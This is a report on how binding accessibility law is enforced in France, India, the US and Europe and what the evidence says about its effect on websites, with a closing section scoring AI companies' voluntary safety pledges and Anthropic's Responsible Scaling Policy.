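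Carrefour could not use this defence, because its turnover is far above both thresholds. It argued that its site already met 71% of the RGAA criteria, up from 51%, that the site changed daily, and that the court should look only at whether disabled people could use the service. On 4 June 2026 a court in Caen rejected these arguments. According to Taylor Wessing, the judge required an assessment of each criterion and held that the site "cannot be merely a little accessible, it must be fully accessible". Much of the evidence came from Carrefour's own audit, which found missing image descriptions, weak contrast and poorly labelled links.

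In the Domino's case in California, Judge Bernal applied the opposite test, asking whether blind customers could use the site. The French approach is easier to predict, since a company can run the tests itself before anyone sues. It is also harsher, because a site can fail even if most blind customers can shop on it. Silktide (2026) describes the French court's position as an obligation of result, meaning that effort and progress do not count, so Bank of America's promise of "best efforts" in 2000 would not have been enough.

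The order gave Carrefour six months, until December 2026, to make its site and app fully accessible. After that, it owes €500 for each day of delay, or €182,500 for a full year. Carrefour's worldwide annual revenue is about €90 billion, so the penalty alone gives it little reason to hurry. A French judge can set a higher penalty later. The court also awarded the associations a provisional €10,000. It refused their request to suspend the site because that would have shut out every other customer as well.

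Both rulings are interim decisions by first-instance courts, and Carrefour reserved the right to appeal. They also do not settle the threshold question, because Carrefour would have had a duty under either law. The hearing against E.Leclerc was set for 22 September 2026, and Picard's had no confirmed date as of June.

Luken (2026), in *France's major court decision supporting digital accessibility under the EAA*, reports that in June several French associations also announced a class action over the government's tax website, based on the 2005 law and the rules for public bodies.

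### Why the EU legislated

American federal agencies had binding web standards about fifteen years before the EU's Web Accessibility Directive. But the EU now requires online shops to be accessible and supports that requirement with a technical standard, while the United States has no equivalent.

One reason is that Europeans had no general EU law like the ADA to sue under. EU law has banned disability discrimination in employment since 2000, but a 2008 proposal to extend the ban to goods and services stalled because every government had to agree. Some countries had their own laws, but EU law contained no broad duty that judges could extend to websites, so when the targets failed, new legislation was the main option left.

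Trade also gave the EU a reason to act. Both directives rest on its power to remove barriers between national markets, which it can use without unanimity. A company that sells in ten countries would rather follow one set of accessibility rules than ten. Wilson quotes the Commission listing lower costs and easier cross-border trade among the benefits for business.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also requires governments to set and monitor minimum accessibility standards for both public and private services. *Accessibility and the Limits of the Equality Act 2010* (Lawson, 2025) cites a 2013 decision in which the UN committee found Hungary in breach because a private bank's services were not accessible to blind customers. The EU joined the convention in 2010, but a 2012 US Senate vote fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to ratify it.

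The United Kingdom is a rough test of these explanations. It ratified the convention in 2009 and has rules for public websites that date from its EU membership, but it left the EU before the EAA applied. Lawson writes that government commitments to strengthen the rules for private websites appear to have stalled, and that disabled people depend on "expensive and high-risk litigation by individuals". The convention alone was evidently not enough to produce stronger rules there. One country can't settle the matter, but this suggests that the EU's interest in a single market was a major reason its own rules became binding.

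The form of the law also affects how easily a later government can undo it. The US Justice Department started, abandoned, revived and postponed its web rules under three presidents without needing a vote in Congress. Repealing or delaying an EU directive requires a proposal from the Commission and approval by both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. National authorities can still decline to enforce a directive, as Denmark's has done.

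## India: a court strikes down rules for being only recommendations

India's disability law applies to every service provider, public or private, so it covers more businesses than the EU's. Unlike the American law, it expressly mentions information technology. It also requires the government to write binding technical standards. In 2017 the government issued a rule that looked binding but mostly referred to non-binding guidelines. The Supreme Court held in November 2024 that this made the rule unlawful, and gave the government three months to write a binding one. For websites and apps, the replacement was apparently still a draft two years later.

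### The Act and Rule 15

The Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016 came into force in April 2017. Three of its sections matter most for websites, as Chief Justice Chandrachud explained in *Rajive Raturi versus Union of India* (2024):

- Under section 40, the central government "shall" make rules that set accessibility standards for buildings, transport, information and communication technology, and other services to the public.
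- Under section 46, all service providers must follow those rules within two years of their publication.
- Under section 89, anyone who breaks the Act or its rules faces a fine of up to 10,000 rupees (a little over $100) the first time, and between 50,000 and 500,000 rupees after that.

Rule 15 of the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Rules 2017 was supposed to supply the standards. It stated that every establishment "shall comply" with a list of documents, most of them issued by government ministries. For websites, the list named the Guidelines for Indian Government Websites (GIGW), so a private shop had to follow a manual the government had written for its own sites. The current version, GIGW 3.0, is aligned with WCAG 2.1 Level AA, according to Prokerala's *Govt showcases India's digital accessibility initiatives to UN disability rights expert* (2026).

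In May 2023 the government added IS 17802, a standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards, to Rule 15. One part of the standard contains the requirements and the other contains the tests for them. The Bureau adapted it from the European standard EN 301 549, so WCAG entered Indian law partly through Europe. By late 2024 Rule 15 listed seventeen documents, on subjects including airports, police stations and rural toilets.

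### The Raturi case

Rajive Raturi, a blind man who works for a human rights organisation, petitioned the Supreme Court in 2005. He wanted roads, public transport and other public facilities to be safe and accessible for people with visual impairments. His petition was still pending when Parliament replaced the disability law of 1995 with the 2016 Act.

In December 2017 the court set out eleven action points on matters including government buildings, railways, airports and information technology. It ordered the central government and all the states to file sworn reports on their compliance. Most states missed the three-month deadline. In July 2018 the court complained that the central government's report "lacked material particulars" and prescribed a format for all the reports. By January 2019 every state had filed something, but many had ignored the format or left out target dates. The judges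 called the states' attitude "indifferent" and threatened to make the states' most senior civil servants attend in person.

In November 2023, with progress still poor, the court asked the Centre for Disability Studies at NALSAR University of Law to investigate conditions in practice. The centre consulted 52 experts and received reports from fourteen states and three union territories. It traced the slow progress to a legal fault in Rule 15, which had turned Parliament's system of compulsory rules into self-regulation.

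### Why "shall" was not enough

Neither Raturi nor the government wanted the court to strike down Rule 15. Raturi's lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, asked the court to declare all the listed documents binding because the rule used the word "shall". The government's lawyer agreed that the framework was compulsory. Chandrachud accepted that the rule's opening words were mandatory, but found that the documents themselves were written as recommendations.

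The guidelines on public buildings are more than 400 pages long. Their stated aims are to "sensitize", "recommend" and "guide", and they use phrases such as "it is desirable for". The port guidelines are "illustrative in nature". According to the airport document, success is expected to come "over time", although the Act sets fixed deadlines.

If a guideline only describes a ramp as desirable, a builder who leaves it out has still complied, so a rule that everyone "shall comply" with the guideline doesn't make the ramp mandatory. Yet under the Act, officials must refuse permission for a new building that breaks the accessibility rules, and can fine the owner, neither of which they can sensibly do when the rules only make suggestions.

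Chandrachud also found that the documents would not work as binding rules because they contradict each other. Almost all of them cover accessible toilets, for example, but their requirements and measurements differ, so a builder could not know which were compulsory.

Parliament may leave details to the government, but the government's rules must be consistent with the Act. This Act was meant to compel compliance, but Chandrachud found that Rule 15 contained "recommendatory guidelines, under the garb of mandatory rules". The rule described an ideal but set no minimum, and he wrote that "a ceiling without a floor is hardly a sturdy structure". He therefore held that Rule 15(1) was *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers the Act had given the government.

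The American appeals court in the Domino's case had also faced a binding duty without a binding technical standard, and decided that the duty could be enforced anyway. Chandrachud instead treated the government's failure to set a binding standard as a breach of Parliament's instructions.

Chandrachud's reasoning fits the digital standard, IS 17802, less well than the others. All three documents he examined in detail cover buildings, ports or airports. IS 17802 contains testable requirements, including WCAG's minimum contrast ratio, so a website that uses the grey text with a ratio of 4.48 fails regardless of what anyone considers desirable. Chandrachud acknowledged that some of the listed documents call themselves mandatory codes, but nobody had separated them from the advisory ones. He could have kept the precise standards and struck out the rest, but he left that sorting to the government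 and struck down all of Rule 15(1).

### What was left to enforce

The court ordered the government to write mandatory rules by 8 February 2025, in consultation with the NALSAR centre and everyone else affected. The government could do this by selecting the non-negotiable requirements from the existing guidelines.

Until then, a company could argue that it had no valid standard to break. The court tried to prevent this by saying that progressive compliance with the existing standards "must continue unabated". But it did not explain how an unlawful rule could support a fine, and it directed officials to impose the Act's penalties "once these mandatory rules are prescribed". Section 89 also punishes breaches of the Act itself, but this is of limited help because section 46 requires service providers only to follow the rules.

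The government has continued to act as if the rule were still in force. In November 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology presented IS 17802 to a UN expert on disability rights as enforceable under the 2023 amendment, Prokerala reports. That amendment added a clause to the rule that the court had struck down.

### Pragya Prasun: digital access as a constitutional right

A second Supreme Court judgment gave disabled people an argument that does not depend on Rule 15. Indian banks and other financial companies must verify their customers' identity, and many do so through an app. The customer may have to photograph their face and blink to prove they are a live person. Pragya Prasun and other acid attack survivors could not pass these checks because their injuries prevented them from blinking. Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, brought a related case about steps that blind people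 could not complete alone.

On 30 April 2025 the court decided both cases together. It declared digital access part of the right to life and personal liberty, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *SEBI mandates digital accessibility compliance for all regulated entities* (2025). The judges issued twenty directions to the government and regulators. One required the central bank to allow ways other than blinking to prove that a customer is live.

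A constitutional right is harder for a ministry to weaken than a rule it wrote itself, but it is much less precise. A developer can't work out from the word "access" how dark the text must be, so the court still needed regulators to turn its judgment into instructions.

### Complaints about apps

Disabled people can complain to the Chief Commissioner for Persons with Disabilities, whom the central government appoints under the Act, or to a commissioner in their state. Rahul Bajaj, a blind lawyer, complained to the Chief Commissioner about Practo, an app for finding doctors and booking appointments. The Chief Commissioner decided that the accessibility duty applied to private companies such as Practo and told it to fix its service. The Indian Act refers to service providers, so the duty could apply to Practo even though it had no premises.

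In 2025 the Chief Commissioner's office also fined 155 public and private organisations 10,000 rupees each over digital accessibility. Each fine was the legal maximum for a first breach, but together they came to only 1.55 million rupees, or roughly $17,000. Target paid about 350 times that total in a single settlement.

People can also take complaints about an app to the ordinary courts. In 2026 the Delhi High Court issued an order about the app of the ride-hailing company Rapido.

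### The stock market regulator

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), India's financial markets regulator, responded to the Pragya Prasun judgment within about three months. Its circular of 31 July 2025, *Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 and rules made thereunder*, requires "mandatory compliance" from all the firms SEBI regulates. These include stock exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories, as The Week's *Sebi asks MIIs to ensure digital access to persons with disabilities* (2025) reports. TaxGuru, which reproduces the circular, summarises it as also applying standards "such as WCAG 2.1 and GIGW" to purchasing.

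SEBI could act quickly because it already supervised these firms and had a system for collecting their reports. But the firms kept asking for more time. They originally had until 31 October 2025 to audit their platforms. SEBI moved that deadline to 30 April 2026 and the deadline for repairs to 31 July 2026, according to Rediff's *Sebi Extends Digital Accessibility Compliance Deadline*.

On the day the repairs were due, SEBI gave firms until 31 October 2026 for both the audits and the repairs. TaxGuru's *SEBI Extends Digital Accessibility Audit and Remediation Timeline to October 31, 2026* reports that SEBI had received further requests and reviewed firms' compliance. SEBI had now postponed the audit deadline by exactly a year. In September, the National Stock Exchange (NSE) reminded brokers of the October date in *Submission of Accessibility Audit Report for Digital Platforms* (2026).

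Part of the difficulty was that many brokers offer customers the same trading software from an outside supplier, and dozens of separate audits of one product would be wasteful. NSE's *Compliance Guidelines for Digital Accessibility Circular* (2026) addressed this, but only on 16 July, fifteen days before the audit reports were due. A broker that uses the standard software may submit the supplier's audit report. A broker that has customised the software in a way that affects accessibility needs its own audit. In both cases, the auditor must hold a certificate from the International Association of Accessibility Professionals.

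The supplier has no regulatory duty to provide a report, and the broker alone is responsible for compliance. As under the American purchasing rules, the customer has to put pressure on the software company through its contract, but the Indian scheme requires a certified auditor.

### The draft rules of July 2026

Work on the mandatory rules began soon after the Raturi judgment. In December 2024 the government's Department of Empowerment of Persons with Disabilities (DEPwD) and the NALSAR centre were recruiting specialists for a group on digital technology. But DEPwD did not open a public consultation on draft digital standards until June 2025, more than four months after the court's deadline (DEPwD, 2025). A separate draft for buildings followed in January 2026 (DEPwD, *Gazette Notification on Draft Rules for Non-Negotiable Accessibility Standards for Buildings*, 2026).

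The draft rules for digital technology, published on 20 July 2026, would require websites, apps, software, electronic documents and digital devices to meet IS 17802. IndiaLaw's *The New Accessibility Conformance Regime* explains that they would also apply to foreign companies that offer such products to people in India. If a sector's own standard is stricter, that standard would prevail.

Each organisation would have to publish an accessibility conformance report, like those that American agencies request from vendors, with test results and examples for each requirement. The report would need one version for people and another that software can process, so that an authority could check thousands of reports automatically. The organisation would also have to retest the product before releasing any major change, and update the report at least every two years. It could not defend itself by saying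 that it had relied on a supplier's report if it had not checked that report.

A qualified evaluator must prepare, review or verify each report and include their name and credentials in it. The qualifications cover expertise in accessibility testing but do not require independence from the company. A senior manager must sign the report and is responsible for its accuracy. Authorities may act against false or misleading reports.

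The deadlines run from the publication of the final rules and depend partly on turnover:

| Time after publication | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 90 days | Government bodies make accessibility a mandatory condition of purchasing |
| 1 year | Organisations with a turnover of at least 5 billion rupees (a little over $50 million) meet the basic standards |
| 18 months | Smaller organisations meet the basic standards |
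| 2 years | Everyone complies fully |

The Indian draft's purchasing rule is stricter than Section 508, which lets an agency buy the most accessible product available even if it does not fully comply. The draft forbids government bodies from buying, deploying, upgrading or renewing anything that does not comply, which could leave an office without payroll software if no such product complies.

The draft's schedules refer to the latest version of IS 17802, whereas the American rule for state and local governments specifies a fixed edition of its standard. This keeps the Indian law up to date without another rulemaking. It also lets the Bureau of Indian Standards change what companies must do, and a company might object, as Domino's did, that it had no fair notice.

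Under the draft, a complaint would go through three stages before reaching the Chief Commissioner or a state commissioner. Suppose a customer with low vision can't read the grey text in a shopping app. She must first complain to the company's grievance officer, who has 30 days to resolve the problem. If that fails, she has 30 days to go to a designated officer at the relevant ministry or regulator, who has 45 days to deal with it. She then has another 30 days to appeal to a more senior officer, who also has 45 days. The three stages could take 180 days, including 120 for the officers to act. She would keep her other legal remedies.

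The fines stay small because the government cannot raise them without amending the Act. For a company at the 5 billion rupee threshold, the maximum fine for a repeated breach is 0.01% of a year's turnover. A more serious threat is that, under the draft, a regulator or ministry could suspend or cancel the registration or approval of a company that persistently fails to comply. A company might challenge that penalty on the same grounds used to strike down Rule 15, since section 89 provides only for fines and a rule may not go beyond its Act. This challenge would be less likely to succeed against a regulator that already has the power to cancel licences under another law.

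The public could comment until 19 August 2026, according to Lexplosion's *Proposing mandatory digital accessibility standards for ICT products and services*. The government does not appear to have issued the final rules. If it issued them on 1 January 2027, large companies would have until January 2028 and full compliance would be due in January 2029. The Act's two-year deadline for service providers, counted from the original 2017 Rules, expired in June 2019.

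### Who is supposed to deliver

In July 2026 the Supreme Court noted that India had not had a full-time Chief Commissioner to enforce the Act since 2019 (Mohanty 2026, *SC tells Centre to discuss disability act with experts*). The top civil servant in the disability department was doing the job alongside their own. Section 40 requires the government to consult the Chief Commissioner when it writes accessibility rules, so the department was in effect consulting its own head. That civil servant was also responsible for hearing complaints against government bodies.

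The court gave the central government four weeks to appoint a Chief Commissioner and two additional commissioners, and gave the states the same time to fill their own posts. Delhi missed the deadline, and in October the Delhi High Court told the territory's government to appoint a State Commissioner within another four weeks (Thapliyal, 2026, *Appoint State Commissioner For Persons With Disabilities Within Four Weeks*). By 23 October, Delhi's Lieutenant Governor had chosen the para-athlete Suvarna Raj (Webindia123, 2026, *Delhi LG appoints Paralympian and Asian Para Games 2026 Gold Medalist*).

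Delhi needed two court orders to fill one post, but a judge can at least see whether a post is still empty. Making a government issue rules is harder. The Supreme Court can set dates and summon officials, but it has left the drafting to the government, and it wanted a wide consultation, which takes time. At the July hearing, it did not penalise the government for being more than seventeen months late. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Tells Centre to Plug Gaps in Disability Accessibility Rules* (2026) reports that the court asked for "threadbare" consideration of suggestions from experts and litigants. That may well produce better rules. But the court plans to take up the case again only after the government has issued them, so the timing of the next hearing depends on the government, which has already missed the deadline.

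## How accessible websites became under binding law

Evidence that a legal duty exists does not show that anyone enforces it, or that enforcement reduces harm. For example, a town council may have a legal duty to use readable text on its website, and a regulator may make it darken its pale grey text. A blind resident may still be unable to submit the council's online form because of a different fault.

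The answer to the first question is in statutes and court rulings. Most published figures fall between the second and third questions, because they count WCAG failures found in tests rather than people who can't use a site because of them.

### A yearly scan of a million home pages

The largest set of measurements is the WebAIM Million. Every year since 2019, WebAIM has run its testing tool, WAVE, on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WAVE examines each page's code after the page's scripts have run. WebAIM (2025) counts a barrier as an error only if it notably affects users and very likely fails WCAG at Level A or AA.

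| Year | Home pages with detected failures | Errors per page | Elements per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | | |
| 2020 | 98.1% | | |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 | 887 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 | 1,050 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 |

An element is a piece of the page's code, such as a heading, an image or a button. The share of failing pages fell by less than two percentage points in seven years, and the increase in the last scan reversed more than a third of the progress made up to 2025. Ott (2026), who compiled the percentages in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, thinks a statistician would probably call the latest change normal variation. With a million pages, sampling error is too small to explain the change, but year-to-year changes in the list of popular sites could.

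The percentage also doesn't show how many errors each page has, so a page with one pale heading counts the same as a page with 200 unlabelled buttons. In 2025, 23.4% of home pages had five or fewer errors. WebAIM found that pages with few errors had been improving while pages with many had been getting worse.

The most common failure is low-contrast text. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* found it on 83.9% of home pages, up from 79.1% the year before (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026). A developer can usually fix it by changing a colour value. The contrast criterion is also one of the most exact in WCAG, so doubt about what it requires does not explain why most sites fail it.

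These figures show that the web as a whole changed little while the laws accumulated, but not that binding law has failed. The scan covers the whole world, including many sites with no specific duty. American businesses still have no technical rule, and the European Accessibility Act had applied for only eight months when WebAIM ran the 2026 scan.

### What automated tests miss

Automated tools can check only 20 to 30% of the success criteria, according to an estimate that the European Commission (2022) cites in its evaluation of the Web Accessibility Directive. One company that sells such tools says they find 57% of accessibility issues. Both figures could be right, because a few easily checked criteria account for a large share of issues.

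Automated tools can detect whether an image has a text description, but they often can't determine whether the description is useful. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, 13.4% of the images with descriptions had questionable or repetitive ones, such as "image" or a file name. That check would not catch a fluent description of the wrong product.

Language models may find more of these faults. *AccessGuru* (2025) used one to examine 16 web pages and reported 104 faults of meaning, while an earlier dataset had recorded none for the same pages. The comparison is rough because the pages had changed in the meantime.

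WebAIM's scan also covers only home pages. A shop could pass it and still have three unlabelled boxes on its payment page. WebAIM says that the rate of full conformance is certainly lower than its figures suggest.

### US federal agencies

Federal agencies have had binding web accessibility standards since the early 2000s, longer than almost anyone else, but for much of that time nobody published how well they complied. Congress ordered an annual assessment in 2022, after the Justice Department had gone more than a decade without issuing its own, according to Government Executive (2025).

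For the General Services Administration's (GSA) *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, 60 agencies reported on the accessibility of their own technology. According to the report, only 37% of their most viewed public web pages fully conformed, and 12 agencies had not tested theirs. Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA’s latest Section 508 assessment* gives the previous year's figure as 23%, but GSA warns against comparing the two years because fewer agencies responded in 2025 and fewer scored zero for lack of testing.

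A second figure in the report looks much better, with 72% of the public pages that agencies tested during the year fully conforming. The true rate for all pages is probably lower, because agencies tested only 37% of their roughly 1.7 million pages, and those that test more widely tend to report lower conformance.

The report also shows gaps in enforcement. Almost half the agencies (48%) nearly always include accessibility requirements when they invite bids, but only 30% nearly always check what the supplier delivers. Agencies with better purchasing procedures did not have noticeably more accessible technology. Of the 36 agencies that scored well on policies, purchasing and testing combined, 20 still had low conformance.

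About 70% of agencies set no deadline for repairs. Among those that did, 80 to 90% said they usually met it. Agencies that set deadlines may already be more committed, but the result suggests that repairs are often feasible when someone requires them.

The government "continues to fall short of its legal and statutory obligations", according to the U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026). GSA has asked Congress to strengthen enforcement.

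### Public bodies in Europe

In the first round of monitoring under the Web Accessibility Directive, 25 member states tested 10,412 websites and 298 apps. They used quick, mostly automated checks for most sites and in-depth checks for a smaller number. Very few sites and apps fully complied, and none failed completely.

Nearly everything was "partially compliant", a category that runs from almost perfect to barely usable. The Commission notes that experts have no agreed way to weigh failures by their effect on users. A page may still be usable if an image lacks a description, but a menu that traps keyboard users can stop them from finishing a task. Countries also tested against different criteria, so their results can't be ranked.

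A fully accessible website still violates the directive if it has no accessibility statement. A site with a serious barrier can comply if removing the barrier would be a disproportionate burden and the statement explains this.

Austria's results can be compared over time because its monitors have tested in much the same way since 2020. FFG, the Austrian research agency that compiles the results, reports that the monitors examine 23 websites in depth each year. According to FFG's *Development 2022 to 2024*, 51% of sites failed more than half of the WCAG criteria in 2020–21, compared with 9%, or two of the 23 sites, in 2024. The average number of failed criteria fell from 25 to 20, though a small part of that drop came from W3C declaring one criterion obsolete. No site met every criterion, and apps did not improve.

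The National Disability Authority's *Ireland’s Annual Monitoring Report 2025* shows that accessibility errors per page fell from 14 to 11 in a year, but the share of pages with no errors also fell, from 58.9% to 47.9%.

### What happens after a regulator writes

The British monitors report each fault to the organisation and then check whether it has been fixed, which the others mostly don't do. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers 1,203 websites and 21 apps, tested under rules that came from the EU directive. Of the websites, 1,151 had a partly automated check of a few pages, and only ten of those had no faults.

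Organisations normally had 12 weeks to make repairs. By then, 303 of the 1,151 sites were acceptable, meaning the owner had fixed the faults or had a short-term plan to do so. After further correspondence, the number rose to 640. Across all the tests, organisations fixed 55% of the 29,787 faults. The monitors passed the remaining cases to the equality regulators. The regulator for Great Britain wrote to 93 public bodies in England and Wales, and 66 complied without formal enforcement.

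This is probably the best evidence that enforcement changes websites. There was no comparison group, but thousands of specific faults are unlikely to have disappeared by coincidence within months of a letter.

The repairs don't always last. The Government Digital Service compared two rounds of tests on 47 sites and found that faults per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0. But of the 23 sites that were acceptable at the end of the first round, six were not at the end of the second. Six others became acceptable, so the total stayed at 23.

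Users rarely complain, so a regulator that waited for complaints would find very few of these faults. British monitors received 12 complaints in almost three years, and Austrian complaint bodies handled 80 in three years.

### Whether disabled people notice

Surveys come closer to measuring harm. The Commission's evaluation includes an easy-to-read survey of 656 people, most of them disabled, and 57% of respondents said government websites had become easier to use over three years. In the main public consultation, also 57% disagreed that disabled people could use online information as well as others can. Both results make sense if government websites improved from a low starting point.

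Businesses had made less visible progress a year after the European Accessibility Act began to apply. In a survey of blind and vision-impaired people by the charity Vision Ireland, 3% had noticed an improvement in websites and digital services, and 43% reported none. Nearly a third did not know the law existed (Irish Tech News, *EU accessibility law ‘failing in practice’, new research suggests*, 2026), so they were unlikely to complain when a company ignored it.

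### How much of this did the law cause?

Evidence that lawsuits made websites more accessible is limited. Researchers compared archived pages of a few organisations that faced lawsuits with those of similar companies that did not, and with a random control group. They found some evidence that the lawsuits improved accessibility at Southwest Airlines, Priceline and the Atlanta transit authority, but weaker evidence for AOL and Claire's. Southwest had won its case, while Claire's had signed a settlement promising an accessible site, so any effect of the lawsuits did not depend simply on who won.

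Comparisons between sectors cover far more sites but are harder to interpret. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, home pages on .gov, the domain for American governments, averaged 19.6 errors, while those of shopping sites averaged 71.2. Retailers also face most of the lawsuits, but plaintiffs look for sites with faults, so the comparison doesn't show that lawsuits make sites worse. Government sites are also easier to make accessible because they have less advertising and fewer products to display.

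Average error counts can easily mislead. *Beyond Checklist Compliance* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi websites, reports an average of 25.6 WAVE errors on government sites and 46.7 on non-government sites. But half of the non-government sites had 21 errors or fewer, so a few very bad sites had pulled up the average. Non-government sites scored better on a second tool.

India does not appear to publish regular audits of its government's websites and apps. WebAIM's 2025 scan included 11,286 home pages on the .in domain, both public and private, which averaged 57.1 errors, 12% above the worldwide average. *Non-Western Perspectives on Web Inclusivity* (2025) reports that Indian sites had fewer violations than those in Bangladesh and Vietnam, and credits the 2016 Act. The Act may not explain the difference, because the countries differ in many other ways and the Act's technical rule consisted largely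 of recommendations for most of the time since it passed.

Shopping sites show faint signs of progress. They still averaged 71 errors in 2026, according to Retail Focus (2026), while the average for all sites rose by 10%. The new European duty might have helped, but one year's figures aren't enough to tell.

The postponed American rule could provide a better test. Governments serving just over 50,000 people must comply a year before those serving just under 50,000, and the two groups should otherwise be similar. If the new dates hold, researchers could compare the two groups by scanning their websites between April 2027 and April 2028.

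### Why change has been slow

Most private companies have only a small chance of being sued in any one year, and settling may look cheaper than a thorough repair. In The Economist's *An explosion of lawsuits is not making websites more accessible*, a UsableNet executive argues that lawsuits have "significantly" improved accessibility, but admits that large companies may make this calculation. A New York lawyer who represents plaintiffs, and so had reason to defend the suits, told the magazine he was not sure they had a wider "deterrent effect".

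Websites can also become less accessible after they are repaired. The Government Digital Service found that knowledge of accessibility can be lost when staff leave or change jobs. Advertisements from outside the site can also add faults. *Accessibility Issues in Ad-Driven Web Applications* (2024) tested websites with and without their advertisements, and 66.7% had more violations with them. A site's own developers can hardly fix these violations, because each visitor may see different advertisements.

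The average home page has also grown, with 62% more elements in 2026 than in 2021. Over the same period, the error rate fell from one in 17 elements to one in 26. If pages had stayed at their 2021 size, the 2026 rate would mean about 35 errors per page instead of 56. WebAIM warns against relying on this rate, since many elements are invisible containers that dilute it. A screen reader user still has to deal with all the errors on a page, whatever its size.

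Some of the added code is ARIA, a set of labels meant to tell screen readers what a custom-built menu or button does. In 2025, pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. Complex pages use more ARIA, so it may not have caused the errors, but developers sometimes use it incorrectly. WebAIM found that 35% of ARIA menus introduced barriers.

Some companies buy an overlay, a widget meant to correct a page in the visitor's browser, instead of repairing the code. When a shop's basket button has no name in the code, the overlay has to infer what the button does. Companies that use overlays still get sued, and the US government has brought a case against an overlay seller over its claims about its product.

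## AI companies' safety pledges since 2023: kept, changed and dropped

Most websites still break accessibility rules that regulators and courts can enforce. AI companies kept some of their safety pledges, including a few that were expensive to keep, even though the pledges had no legal force for about their first two years. The best-known pledge was Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic removed it in February 2026, after 29 months, without ever having paused under it.

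### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, partly through outside red teams (people who try to make a model misbehave). They agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

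The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could therefore sign without taking on any immediate obligations. When the September group joined, the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Sixteen companies signed, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind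 already had such frameworks, and the Seoul agreement committed the other signatories to the same practice and set a deadline.

| Pledge | Deadline | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None; they were to last until regulation covered the same issues | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | February 2025, for publishing a framework | Nobody |
| Each company's own framework, from 2023 | Usually before a model reaches a stated capability | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers |

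### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and checks for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024. For "empower trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

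The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their practices already matched the commitments more closely when they signed.

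The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence. The method could also raise scores. Companies that make no audio or images received full credit for the commitment on marking AI-generated content, which is partly why it had the highest average, 92%.

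Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and the other five met at most two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but these scores could not produce an average above 21%, so 17% must be the right figure. Secrecy may explain some of the zeros, since a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. It doesn't explain why eight companies also scored zero for bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report faults and only work if outsiders know about them.

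### Missed dates and missing reports

The promise to publish a safety framework is easy to check. METR's December 2025 survey listed twelve companies with a framework, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, therefore, eight of the twenty signatories, including Samsung and the French developer Mistral AI, still had none ten months after the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but released it after six.

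Reports on individual models caused more argument. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

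One company relied on the meaning of "release" and the other on the meaning of "frontier", and no third party had the authority to decide what either word meant. A judge could have settled a similar dispute under the Netflix or H&R Block decrees.

### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best case to follow in detail because it was the first framework and Anthropic has kept a public record of its changes. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments tied to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable.

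If tests showed that a new model could help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to pause unless its ASL-3 safeguards were in place. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones, and better security for the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and planned to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

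Anthropic hoped that the policy would also influence others, and that similar documents would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation. This happened to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks.

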